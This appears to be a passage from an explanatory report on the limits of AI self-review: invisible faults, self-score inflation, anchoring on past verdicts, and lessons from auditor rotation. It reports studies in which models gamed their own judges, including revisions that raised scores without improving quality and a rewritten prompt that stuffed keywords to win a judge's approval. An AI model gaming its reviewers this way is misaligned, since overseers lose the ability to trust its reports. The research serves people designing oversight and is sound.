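The table shows what happens to a draft that starts with 100 faults when b = 0.3 and q = 0.5. About 65% of the faults remain after one round and 34% after four, and further rounds can't bring the share below 30%.

| Round | Faults before the round | Caught and fixed | Faults left | Hit rate in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 35 | 65 | 35% |
| 2 | 65 | 17.5 | 47.5 | 27% |
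| 3 | 47.5 | 8.8 | 38.8 | 18% |
| 4 | 38.8 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 11% |
| 10 | 30.1 | 0.07 | 30.1 | 0.2% |

The hit rate falls by two-thirds in four rounds, even though b and q stay constant, because faults the reviewer can't detect make up a growing share of those that remain. Clearing the reviewer's context window would not bring the hit rate back up.

The reviewer's own log can't reveal b. If the draft starts with N faults, the expected number caught in round k is

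N(1 − b) × q(1 − q)^(k−1)

The expected number of faults caught in each round depends on N and b only through N(1 − b), the number of faults the reviewer can see. Suppose one draft has 14 faults, all visible to the reviewer, and another has 20, six of them invisible. With q = 0.5, the reviewer is expected to catch 7 faults in the first round of either draft, 3.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third. Both logs eventually stop recording new faults, but by then the first draft is sound and the second still has six faults.

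If the log shows that catches halve each round, q is about a half, and the number of visible faults remaining is about equal to the number caught in the last round. That estimate can justify ending this reviewer's rounds, but approving the draft also requires some estimate of b. To estimate b, a developer needs a check that doesn't share the reviewer's blind spots, such as a test or a tool.

When the same model writes and reviews, b is probably large, given how few of their own uncorrected errors Tsui's models caught.

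Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested a related formula. Their model answers the same question repeatedly and sees only its previous answer. It keeps a right answer with probability CL (for "confidence level") and corrects a wrong one with probability CS ("critique score"). Accuracy after t rounds is

Accₜ = U − (CL − CS)^t × (U − Acc₀), with U = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

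where Acc₀ is the starting accuracy and U is the level that accuracy approaches. If CL is 0.95 and CS is 0.20, U is 80%. A model that starts at 60% reaches 65% after one round and about 74% after four. A model that starts at 90% sinks toward the same 80%, because it has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

Yang and colleagues estimated CL and CS from a single round and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. Over five rounds, the predictions closely matched the accuracy of eight models, now outdated, on eight sets of tasks. In their formula, accuracy levels off because the reviewer makes some correct answers wrong. If it never did so, CL would be 1 and accuracy would climb to 100%, so the formula doesn't account for errors that the reviewer can never catch. Real reviewers probably make some correct answers wrong and also miss some errors in every round.

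In a small study of image-editing agents, later attempts were less likely to fix a failed task, as expected when the hardest faults remain. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (Dixit, 2026) reports that cumulative success rose from 62% on the first attempt to 70% on the second, 75% on the third and about 79% by the fifth. The second attempt fixed about 21% of the tasks still unsolved, the third 17%, and the fourth and fifth about 8% each. The later plans mostly repeated earlier ones with minor changes. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Dixit also gives an overall repair rate of 25% to 33%, while the success rates above imply about 45%.

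### Scores that rise while the work does not improve

A reviewer's scores can also rise while the draft gets no better. Wu and Raghunathan saw this in their untrained verifier, and two 2024 papers had already described it in models that are now old.

In *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), six models translated sentences, scored their own translations and revised them for ten rounds. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation. A graduate student also scored a sample of Yoruba-to-English translations by three of the models and found no measurable improvement. GPT-4 scored its own work 8.1 points too high at the start and 14.6 points too high after ten rounds. Gemini's excess grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points.

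In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to have diabetes but no longer did. It reversed the meaning, writing that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated" but did not correct the reversal. GPT-4's own score for the translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

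Some inflation would occur even with an unbiased judge. The procedure kept a revision only if its self-assigned score beat the previous one, so the surviving draft was always the one with the highest score so far. Suppose an original and ten revisions are all equally good, and their scores scatter around the true quality in a bell curve. The highest of the 11 scores will be too high by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Scoring the surviving draft again would remove that part of the inflation, but not the part caused by a consistent preference for the model's own style.

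The other paper, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), links the inflation to the conversation itself. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving the quality the score is supposed to measure. The study used the same model as both writer and judge to improve 23 college application essays over five rounds. Three people graded each version without seeing the others from its series.

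With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which was given one essay at a time and none of the conversation, scored close to the human graders. How GPT-3.5 scores essays on their own therefore can't fully explain the gap. The gap was clear when writer and judge were given the same earlier rounds, and it grew as that shared history lengthened from one round to three. When they were given different amounts of history, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though a test on 23 essays could easily miss a moderate gap. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and human ratings of its later essays were rising.

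Self-attribution bias may have contributed, since the judge in the loop was reading a conversation full of its own model's work. But Pan and colleagues favor the explanation that the writer and judge, as copies of one model, misread the grading criteria in the same way. In their account, the writer then drifts toward essays that exploit this shared misreading, which the judge can't detect.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) later reported the same divergence under stronger pressure, when researchers trained a small model on school mathematics with its own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's pass rate barely moved. The inflation therefore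 came from rewarding the judge's approval rather than from extra training alone.

Repeated revision can raise a judge's approval rate without improving the work, even when no model is being trained. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an agent that looks for defects in code. One rewrite raised the share of explanations that a model judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the precision of the agent's defect reports didn't change. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the new instructions had the agent add a standard preamble full of them to every explanation. The judge had looked reasonably reliable beforehand, matching human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but it matched them only 51.9%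 of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

Wahi points out that an error in the judge causes this only when the error depends on something a revision can change, such as wording or length. A judge that overrates every draft equally still ranks the drafts correctly, so revising to raise its score does no harm. There is much more room for the harmful kind of error in judging an essay's "depth" than in judging arithmetic that a program can check. In Pan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, human and model scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation.

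None of these later results comes from repeating the 2024 design, which used human graders and no training, on a current model. GPT-4's better result suggests that a single loop may inflate scores less in stronger models, but one comparison between two old models is weak evidence.

The damage also depends on what the loop saves. Wahi notes that inflated scores on one draft affect only that draft, while a bad instruction saved in a shared prompt affects every later task. OpenClaw's and Codex's agents can rewrite their own standing instructions, which creates this second risk. However, people can read a saved prompt, compare it with earlier versions and restore an old one.

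## How a record of past approvals affects the next verdict

A saved verdict can also affect later work, because the agent may read it during the next review. In a continuing session, such as OpenClaw's main session, earlier verdicts stay in the conversation. An agent that starts a new session may find them in its notes or a log, or look up similar past cases in a database. Some systems attach the last score to work that returns for another review.

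### An old score on the same work

People's estimates drift toward numbers they have just seen, even meaningless ones. Psychologists call this anchoring. In a well-known experiment, volunteers guessed that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations' members after a wheel of fortune stopped at 10, and 45% after it stopped at 65. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested for anchoring in language models that grade text.

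Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition the model saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another the prompt added that the text was a revision, and in a third it also gave an attempt number and a previous score. That score was random and always below 4, so it carried no information about the text. Across 192,000 attempted evaluations, seven of the eight models scored the texts lower when the prompt included the previous score. The average drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The drop was smallest in code review, at about 0.05 points, compared with roughly 0.3 for stories, summaries and factual answers.

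Every old score in this test was a failing one, so the drop shows that the models' verdicts depended on past scores, but not that they drift toward leniency. A high old score might not raise verdicts by as much as a low one reduced them. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when it was presented as a revision, and about 4.36 when an old score was included. It made little difference whether the old score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the model seems to have reacted mostly to the earlier rejection rather than to the number. On a summary, though, each additional point in the old score raised the new one by about 0.27 points.

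Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on that summary, again with GPT-4.1 only. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points, and warning it to disregard the old score produced a drop of 0.46 points.

The researchers also used 441 real marketing messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3%, or about 48% fewer, when the prompt included the wrong label and the other metadata. When the researchers attached a random wrong label to each of the other 219 messages, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. None of those 219 messages was compliant, so about half of the random labels should have wrongly marked a message as compliant. These cases matter most for rubber-stamping, but the results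 don't separate them from the other wrong labels.

The warning did work on these messages. With it, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was there. With step-by-step reasoning, the wrong label still lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. A developer can't assume that either remedy will work as well on one task as on another.

### A run of verdicts on other items

Most of the verdicts a self-reviewing agent accumulates are about items other than the one it is reviewing. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether some code was ready for production or a comment was appropriate for a forum. Each model answered either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions, whose answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Adding a history changed the model's usual answer in 15.3% of comparisons. A mostly-"yes" history raised the share of "yes"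 answers by about 5 percentage points.

The other two kinds of history appear to have made models say "no" less often, by 10 or 11 points, although Temkit concludes the opposite. The paper's score is the share of "no" answers with the history minus the share without it, and it was negative for both histories. In a separate probe of two small models on code review, "yes" also became more likely after either lopsided history. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, started with only about a 14% chance of saying "yes" to the code, so its "no" answers could hardly have risen by the 45 points attributed to a balanced history. If this reading is right, these two models became readier to approve code after any run of reviews, including a run of rejections. That would resemble the leniency that Mazaheri and Mazaheri found after a completed audit and repair.

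The effect of a mostly-"yes" history, which is the one that matters for a log of approvals, is the same on either reading. Across the 12 models, 5 earlier turns moved verdicts about as much as 50. Llama 3.2 3B was a partial exception, since its chance of saying "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history was 13 points higher at 50 turns than at 5. If approvals make a reviewer laxer, most of the change probably happens within the first few reviews, though Temkit didn't test fewer than five turns.

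Verdicts shifted about twice as much on items where the model wavered even without a history as on other items. Code review was the most affected subject, with 29% of usual answers changing, whereas Kapetanovic and colleagues found it the least affected. The difference may arise because asking whether code is "ready for production" leaves more room for doubt than a detailed scoring guide does. Five outside annotators often disagreed about which of Temkit's code samples were clearly good, clearly bad or borderline.

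Temkit wrote the histories in those tests. In a smaller test, three models judged 21 items in one conversation, so their own answers became the history. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%, which Temkit treats as drift. But the good items came first and the bad ones last, so a perfect reviewer would have produced the same rise.

### Past verdicts and past facts

The verdicts in Temkit's histories were correct, so a run of approvals was also a run of good items. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. The researchers paraphrased nine public policies on matters such as refunds and warranties, and wrote 65 borderline requests, each of which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others. Before deciding, the model saw three past cases that matched the request except for a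 few details. These details made approval correct in one set of cases and denial correct in the other. The researchers then recorded all three cases as approved, all three as denied, or left the decisions out.

In one example, a customer bought a game nine days ago, played it for three hours, and wants a refund because an update removed an advertised feature. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and leaves other requests to discretion. DeepSeek approved this request in none of six tries when the past cases were marked DENY, and in all six when the same cases were marked APPROVE. The table shows approval rates across all 65 requests. Without past cases, the rate was 55.1%.

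| Decision recorded on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing only the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 41.7 points on average. When no decisions were shown, the facts of the past cases had the opposite effect, and approval was 26.2 points lower after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial. GPT-5.6 Luna showed both effects, at 32.7 and 21.0 points. In a separate run on invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason first reduced the effect of the recorded decisions from 55 to 37.5 points, but also made the model stricter in general. Presenting the past cases as a user's message, the model's own message or a database lookup result made no detectable difference.

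Good past cases may lower approval because they show what the new request lacks. Three hours of play looks like too much next to three customers who played for under two. That can be a sensible way to read precedents. Good cases may also raise the standard regardless of what the new request lacks. Yao and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart, but they did check whether the effect moved decisions toward the right answer. Three people judged 40 of the requests from the policies alone. The past facts lowered approval by about 25 points on requests these people would have approved and about 23 points on those they would have denied. Correct denials (hits, in signal detection terms) and mistaken denials (false alarms) therefore rose together, as they do when a criterion shifts, although the estimates are rough with so few requests.

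The similarity of past cases to the current request changed the effect of their decisions much more than the effect of their facts. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, switching their decisions moved approval by 9 points instead of 43, while changing their facts moved it by 22 points instead of 29. Past decisions also had little effect on clear cases. DeepSeek still denied the requests that it always denied without seeing past cases, though the researchers tested this only with the less similar cases.

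### What this predicts for a log full of approvals

The top left cell of the table is the closest match for an agent whose log mostly records sound work that it rightly approved. The approval rate there is 44%, compared with 55% without any past cases. A run of good work could therefore make the next borderline item look worse, and a reviewer with such a log might flag more items than a reviewer with no log.

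The worrying result is in the top right cell, where the past cases deserved denial but were approved, and the model approved 74% of new requests. The risk of rubber-stamping depends less on how many approvals a log contains than on whether any of them were mistakes and whether a similar fault comes back. Suppose an agent once dismissed a failing software test as unreliable and approved the work. When the test fails again, the log will contain a nearly identical case marked as approved.

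Copying past verdicts does not by itself raise the approval rate. As an illustration, suppose that the same borderline fault turns up at every review. The model approves it 74% of the time if the last verdict was an approval and 29% of the time if it was a flag, which are the rates in the table's right-hand column. Approvals then come in runs of about 3.8 reviews and flags in runs of about 3.5. In the long run 52% of the reviews end in approval, slightly fewer than the 59% when the model sees the facts without the decisions. The verdicts have become sticky, but not more lenient. (The rates come from three matching past cases, so a single earlier verdict would probably have less effect.)

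A log of past reviews biases the next verdict toward approval because most of its entries are approvals. Most work is sound, and somebody may repair a flagged fault, which removes it from later reviews, while an approved fault remains and gets approved again. Such a log also makes faults look rare, which can make a reviewer more reluctant to flag them, as in the prevalence effect.

Yao and colleagues ran one test that resembles a continuing session. DeepSeek decided three clear cases itself and then, in the same conversation, a borderline request. It approved the borderline request 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials. The uncertainty range was 26.8 points lower to 5.4 points higher, so the earlier decisions may have had no effect, but there was no sign that the model's own approvals led to more approvals.

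OpenClaw's heartbeat stores an all-clear with hardly any facts attached, whereas Yao and colleagues always showed the facts of past cases. The stored all-clear may therefore lack whatever makes a reviewer stricter, because it includes no good past work to compare against. But it also gives the model little reason to think that the earlier situation resembled the present one, and past verdicts were influential because the cases were similar. Nobody has measured which of these effects matters more for a heartbeat.

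### Auditors and last year's papers

Accountants who audit the same company every year face a similar problem. The common habit of repeating last year's approach is called "same as last year", and *Planned audit hours* (2001) cites research on it going back to 1982. Audit firms often start the new year's working papers by copying in last year's risk ratings and evidence. In *Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments* (Bonner, Majors and Ritter, 2018), auditors with prefilled papers were more likely than those with blank ones to work fast and to keep old ratings for risks that had changed.

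Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with 111 junior auditors. They rated 19 risks, 14 of which had changed since the previous year. Everyone could open last year's file, so the groups differed only in whether the boxes for the new ratings already contained the old ones. Half of each group also read an instruction from their firm to concentrate on whether each risk had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, with an explanation of why that mattered. The percentages below are calculated from the average scores.

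| Working papers | Instruction | Changed risks caught | Unchanged risks wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled | No | 53% | 9% |
| Blank | No | 70% | 37% |
| Prefilled | Yes | 66% | 10% |
| Blank | Yes | 72% | 22% |

Auditors with prefilled papers were no worse at telling changed risks from unchanged ones, counting a caught change as a hit and an altered unchanged risk as a false alarm. Without the instruction, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.4, compared with 0.9 for auditors with blank papers. Their response criterion (c), which measures reluctance to record a change, was 0.65, compared with −0.10. These values are rough because they come from group averages and only five unchanged risks, but they suggest that prefilled papers mainly make auditors more reluctant to record a change.

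That reluctance lowered accuracy in this experiment because most of the risks had changed. If only one risk in ten had changed, the same rates would give 88% correct ratings with prefilled papers and 64% with blank ones. Copying last year's answer works well in a stable company, which may be why people keep doing it, but the errors then fall mostly on the few risks that did change.

The instruction improved the prefilled group's hit rate with hardly any extra false alarms. Bonner, Majors and Ritter had earlier reminded auditors to be sceptical and not to rely merely on previous audits, but this hadn't helped. A self-review prompt could use the more specific approach and ask what has changed since the last check and whether it has got better or worse. The evidence is modest, though. The instruction helped more with prefilled papers than with blank ones, but the difference was only marginally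 statistically significant, and nobody seems to have tried the instruction on a language model.

Last year's conclusion can influence auditors even when nobody copies it into this year's form. In *Is auditor financial decision-making affected by prior audit report information?*, Muñoz-Izquierdo, Camacho-Miñano and colleagues (2024) gave 175 auditors in their first year of work the accounts of an invented company and varied the previous year's opinion. When the accounts were ambiguous, 72% gave a favourable opinion if the previous one was clean, 63% if there was none, and 29% if it raised doubts about the company's survival. When the accounts were clearly poor, 50% still gave a favourable opinion after a clean one, compared with 36% after none. Each group had only 19 to 25 people. Not all of the influence is bias, because last year's doubts are a fair reason for concern this year. A second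 experiment, with 83 auditors, found that the influence weakened with experience.

Past plans also seem to influence new ones. Fay, Jenkins and Popova (2015) varied whether 64 practising auditors knew how the previous year's team had tested for fraud, and found that continuing auditors anchored on the old strategy. This effect is separate from how years with the same client affect an auditor's independence.

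### Hiding or re-deciding past verdicts

Using a fresh conversation for each item keeps the reviewer from copying earlier verdicts, and Temkit recommends it when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. Where that is too expensive, Temkit suggests mixing items that are likely to pass with items that are likely to fail. A developer can mix a batch of essays this way, but an agent has to review its work in the order it comes.

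Keeping only the most recent part of the history may not be enough. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), agents in a maze copied their own earlier moves, good or bad. Agents that saw only their last six steps were still heavily influenced by a poor start, perhaps because those steps were copies of older ones. Cutting the history more drastically worked better.

A fresh start also discards useful information, such as that the same test has failed three times this week. A middle option is to hide the old verdicts but keep the facts. Yao and colleagues tested this and a second method, in which a model re-decides each past case before the reviewer sees it. They built a store of 468 past cases under invented policies and reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions, either at random or among the cases that a search was most likely to return. DeepSeek then decided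 34 borderline requests with three retrieved cases in view. The table shows how many percentage points its decisions moved toward the false records, compared with decisions made from a correct store.

| What DeepSeek saw | Errors at random | Errors in the likeliest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Recorded decisions, with an instruction to re-derive them | 10.8 | 39.2 |
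| Facts without decisions | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Each case re-decided by DeepSeek | −2.0 | 4.9 |
| Each case re-decided by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

In the last row, the model sees no past cases, so false ones can't mislead it. Its decisions still moved by up to 18.6 points because it also lost the influence of the correct decisions in the clean store. The 16.7-point change when the model saw facts without decisions probably has the same cause. Hiding past verdicts completely removes the influence of the wrong ones, but it also removes the benefit of the right ones.

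Re-deciding the cases seems to do better in the table, but that analysis was not in the original plan. The planned measure also counted the re-deciding model's own mistakes. The researchers wanted a reduction of at least 70% on that measure but got 31% to 50%, and each estimate was compatible with no reduction. Re-deciding also takes extra model calls at every review. In a self-review, an agent that missed a fault the first time may well miss it again for the same reason. DeepSeek had an advantage here because it had itself confirmed the correct decisions for more than half of the store.

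Just telling the model to re-derive the past decisions barely helped when the errors were in the cases it was most likely to see. Asking it four times and taking the majority answer didn't help either, because all four answers were biased in the same direction.

Hiding past verdicts has been tested directly, but only in a small test with a single model deciding refund and insurance requests. It hasn't been tested with an agent that reviews its own work over many rounds. Hiding verdicts also doesn't stop the facts of past cases from influencing new decisions. In the main experiment, even with no decisions shown, the approval rate for the same requests was 33% beside good cases and 59% beside bad ones. An agent whose log keeps facts but not verdicts may stop repeating its old mistakes but still judge borderline work by comparison with earlier cases.

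The facts of past cases do seem worth keeping. On 44 requests with a definite answer, DeepSeek was right 96.2% of the time when it saw only the facts of past cases and 89.4% of the time when it saw no past cases. A developer could also have the agent reach a provisional verdict before it opens the log. In a comparable task, auditors who formed their own expectation of an account balance before seeing the client's figure were more likely to detect a misstatement than those who saw the figure first.

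## What happens when the same auditor or inspector keeps returning

An auditor who returns to a company every year has last year's file and knows the business and its managers better each time. Researchers have argued for decades about whether this familiarity improves the audit or makes it worse. Some auditors have checked the same company for ten years or more, so any decline in their work caused by repetition has had time to appear.

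Supporters of keeping the same auditor argue that newcomers don't know where a company's accounts tend to go wrong. *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025) cites interviews in which US audit partners said they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully. Others object that familiarity makes auditors less careful. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) lists the usual worries: auditors repeat stale routines, trust their earlier work too much, grow close to the managers they are supposed to check, and go easy on a client whose future fees they want to keep.

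These worries describe two different failures. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, separate lost independence, which makes auditors less willing to confront the client, from complacency, in which they go on applying the same procedures when new accounting problems arise. They use a 1981 definition of audit quality as the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it:

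chance of both = (chance of discovery) × (chance of reporting, once discovered)

Suppose an auditor discovers 80% of breaches and reports 90% of those, or 72% of all breaches. If friendship with the managers cuts the reporting rate to 60%, only 48% of breaches are reported. If complacency instead cuts the discovery rate to about 53%, the total reported is also about 48%. An outsider who sees only the reports can't tell which has happened, and so can't tell whether the auditor needs more courage to report breaches or a different way of looking for them.

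### Changing the partner or changing the firm

One partner at an audit firm takes charge of a company's audit, so regulators can require a new partner, a new firm or both. A new partner inherits the firm's files and most of the team, so the audit loses little knowledge, while a new firm starts almost from nothing. According to Singer and Zhang, the US Government Accountability Office put the extra first-year cost of a new firm at up to 20% of the cost of the audit. But a partner from another firm is freer to object to what the last auditor accepted, because the predecessor isn't a colleague.

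The United States requires only a change of partner, under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). According to Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must both leave after five consecutive years and stay away for another five. Others on the team can stay for seven years and must then take two off, according to Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011). PwC (2003) mentions an exemption for small audit firms in its questions and answers on the rule.

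The European Union requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change both their audit firm and their audit partners. Article 17 of its 2014 audit regulation, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement* (2016), limits a firm to ten years and lets member states set a lower limit. Guidelines from the CEAOB, the committee of EU audit regulators, explain how member states can also allow longer terms. Partners must leave the audit within seven years, according to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, and then stay away for three years, according to Accountancy Europe's *Audit Rotation 2022* (2022).

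| Who must change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Partner in charge | After 5 years, then 5 away | After 7 years, then 3 away |
| Audit firm | No limit | After 10 years, or up to 20 with a public tender and 24 with a joint audit |

The European Commission argued that changing the partner wasn't enough, because the new partner would still be under pressure to keep the firm's long-standing client. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, also raised the idea of mandatory firm rotation in 2011. Most of the 684 letters it received opposed the idea, and in 2013 the House of Representatives voted to forbid it. South Korea introduced firm rotation in 2006 and dropped it after 2010. Governments have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same evidence, which is mixed.

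### Quality over a partner's term

The best data on partners come from the US regulator's files. Gipper and colleagues used them to follow 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, through 3,852 changes of partner. Since nobody can observe audit quality directly, they used many indirect measures, including whether the company later had to correct that year's accounts, whether the auditor reported weak internal controls, and whether the regulator's inspectors found fault with the audit.

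Almost none of these measures changed over a partner's five years, and the analysis seems to have been sensitive enough to detect small changes. For one common measure, based on accruals (the part of reported profit that comes from timing and estimates instead of cash), the data could have revealed a drift as small as 0.07% of the company's total assets per year.

A new partner's first year took more hours than the previous partner's last, and the hours then fell every year while the fees rose. Because quality held up, much of the fall in hours was probably due to efficiency rather than laziness, as partners learned which questions they no longer needed to ask.

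The one exception to the flat pattern was that companies announced corrections to earlier accounts more often in the two years after a change of partner. A smaller US study by Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, summarised by Biswas and colleagues, found the same thing. Accounts from a partner's fifth year were no more likely to need correcting than those from the first, but errors were more likely to come to light after a new partner arrived. This suggests that the new partner helped even though the old one hadn't been getting worse. Every reviewer has blind spots, and a successor with different ones will find missed errors whenever the handover happens.

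Biswas and colleagues also included smaller companies and audit firms in their sample of 25,756 annual company audits in Australia from 2004 to 2023. They measured the quality of accruals because Australia lacks usable data on corrected accounts. Accrual quality didn't change in the year after a new partner took over, whether or not the five-year rule had forced the switch, and it showed no trend over the rest of the partner's term.

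Audit quality was no better in the first year after a change of audit firm, but it improved from the second to the fifth. This is the opposite of decay, and it fits the idea that a new firm needs time to learn the business. Gipper and colleagues found that new auditors were more likely to report weak internal controls in their first year, which may be the benefit of a fresh look. The regulator's inspectors were also more likely to find fault with that first audit, which suggests that the new auditor was still learning the business.

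Evidence from China points to a different cause. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) had government data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. For Chinese listed companies between 2006 and 2010, adjustments were more frequent in a departing audit partner's last year and the successor's first.

A fresh perspective can explain the extra adjustments in the successor's first year, but not those in the departing partner's last year, when that partner had been on the audit longest. Departing partners were probably stricter because they knew a successor would review their work and didn't want to be embarrassed. They are unlikely to have regained a lost ability to see errors in their final year, so in the middle years they had probably been letting some errors go or looking less hard. An anxious partner might also demand trivial corrections,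 and a count of adjustments doesn't show how many were worth making. Italian auditors similarly became more conservative in the last three years before a compulsory change of firm, according to research that Singer and Zhang cite.

Other studies of partners disagree, though the ones that find harm from rotation have weak data. One examined 527 US companies and reported lower quality after a new partner took over, but it had no data on when partners changed and assumed each served exactly five years. Another found limited evidence of more misstatements after 171 compulsory changes, mostly at large companies.

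These studies provide little evidence about partners who stay for ten years, because the rules no longer allow it. Carey and Simnett (2006) examined Australian audits from before the country introduced its five-year limit in 2004. They found lower quality where a partner had served for more than seven years, specifically at smaller audit firms. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for quality to fall much. Steady quality over a five-year term therefore supports the rule, but it doesn't prove that familiarity is harmless.

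### How long errors go undiscovered

Audit firms can still serve US clients indefinitely, so their tenure varies far more. Singer and Zhang used this variation to study 3,465 misstatements, cases from 2000 to 2013 in which US companies later had to correct their accounts. They counted how many consecutive annual reports contained each error. An error that appeared only in quarterly reports scored 0, one that survived a single annual audit scored 1, and so on. The average was 1.18. A good auditor should stop errors early, so a higher score suggests a worse audit.

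Errors lasted for an average of 0.92 annual reports when the auditor had served for three years or less, and 1.49 when the auditor had served for 11 years or more. Much of that difference arose because companies with long-serving auditors were bigger, older and much more likely to use one of the largest audit firms. After adjusting for such differences, Singer and Zhang estimated that errors were 9.4% shorter with a new auditor, and 6.4% longer with a long-serving one, than with an auditor of medium tenure. These percentages apply to the number of reports plus one, because the model uses logarithms and zero has no logarithm. The estimated gap between new and long-serving auditors is therefore about a third of one annual report.

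Each extra year of tenure was associated with errors lasting about 2% longer during the first ten years, with no detectable difference after that. If the pattern is causal, auditors become slower to find errors during those ten years and then get no slower, so the EU's ten-year limit takes effect after most of the slowdown has happened. Singer and Zhang therefore suggest that any US limit should be shorter than ten years. They also found that the link with tenure was about half as strong after the 2002 reforms, which tightened the rules on audit partners among many other changes.

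A second test used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm brought down by the Enron scandal in 2002. All of its clients had to find a new auditor, including those that would have stayed. Singer and Zhang matched 87 former clients whose accounts already contained an error at the time with 868 similar cases at companies that kept their auditors. The errors lasted for 2.98 annual reports at the former Andersen clients and 3.43 at the others.

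Some Andersen clients followed their old audit team to its new firm, so they would have gotten less of a fresh look. Singer and Zhang couldn't observe which clients did this, so they scored each company from 0 to 5 on how likely it was to have followed the team. The advantage was largest at a score of 0, shrank as the score rose, and disappeared at about 4. This pattern is consistent with the advantage coming from new people rather than just a new firm.

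The new auditors may also have worked harder because any company Andersen had audited looked suspicious. To check, Singer and Zhang tested whether errors ended even sooner at clients of six Andersen offices involved in well-known scandals, and found no significant difference. But only about 16% of the former clients, or roughly 14 companies, came from those offices, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The clients of the other offices were also under some suspicion in 2002, which would have made any difference smaller.

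Even at face value, the Andersen result shows only that replacing an auditor helps to end an error the auditor has already missed, not that the old auditor had become worse over the years. An auditor who missed an error in the first year because they lacked the right expertise would probably miss it again in the second, and a replacement could do better in either year.

The main comparison has another weakness, similar to what happens when a model keeps reviewing one draft. If experienced auditors keep more of the easy errors out of published reports, the errors that remain would be harder and take longer to find, even if the auditors had improved. Singer and Zhang studied only companies that eventually corrected their accounts, so they could not count the errors that auditors prevented or that nobody found. They also did not distinguish errors found by the auditor from those found by the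 company or the authorities.

### Pairs that last are different from the start

Singer and Zhang tried to avoid a problem that affects most research on auditor tenure. Companies and auditors choose each other. A company with messy accounts argues with its auditor more often, and one of them may end the relationship. Some long relationships therefore lasted because the company was easy to audit in the first place.

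A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 100 orderly companies, 5% of which change auditor each year, and 100 troubled ones, 25% of which do. The orderly companies publish misstated accounts in 4% of years and the troubled ones in 12%, and these two rates never change.

| Company | Pairs in year 1 | Original pairs left in year 11 | Accounts misstated |
|---|---|---|---|
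| Orderly | 100 | 60 | 4% |
| Troubled | 100 | 6 | 12% |
| All | 200 | 66 | 8% in year 1, 4.7% in year 11 |

The rate of misstatement would fall from 8% in new relationships to 4.7% in old ones because most of the troubled companies had left, even though no auditor had improved. A researcher who compared the two groups might wrongly conclude that auditors improve with experience. The bias can also run the other way. If companies with something to hide stay with a lenient auditor, long relationships will look worse than they are.

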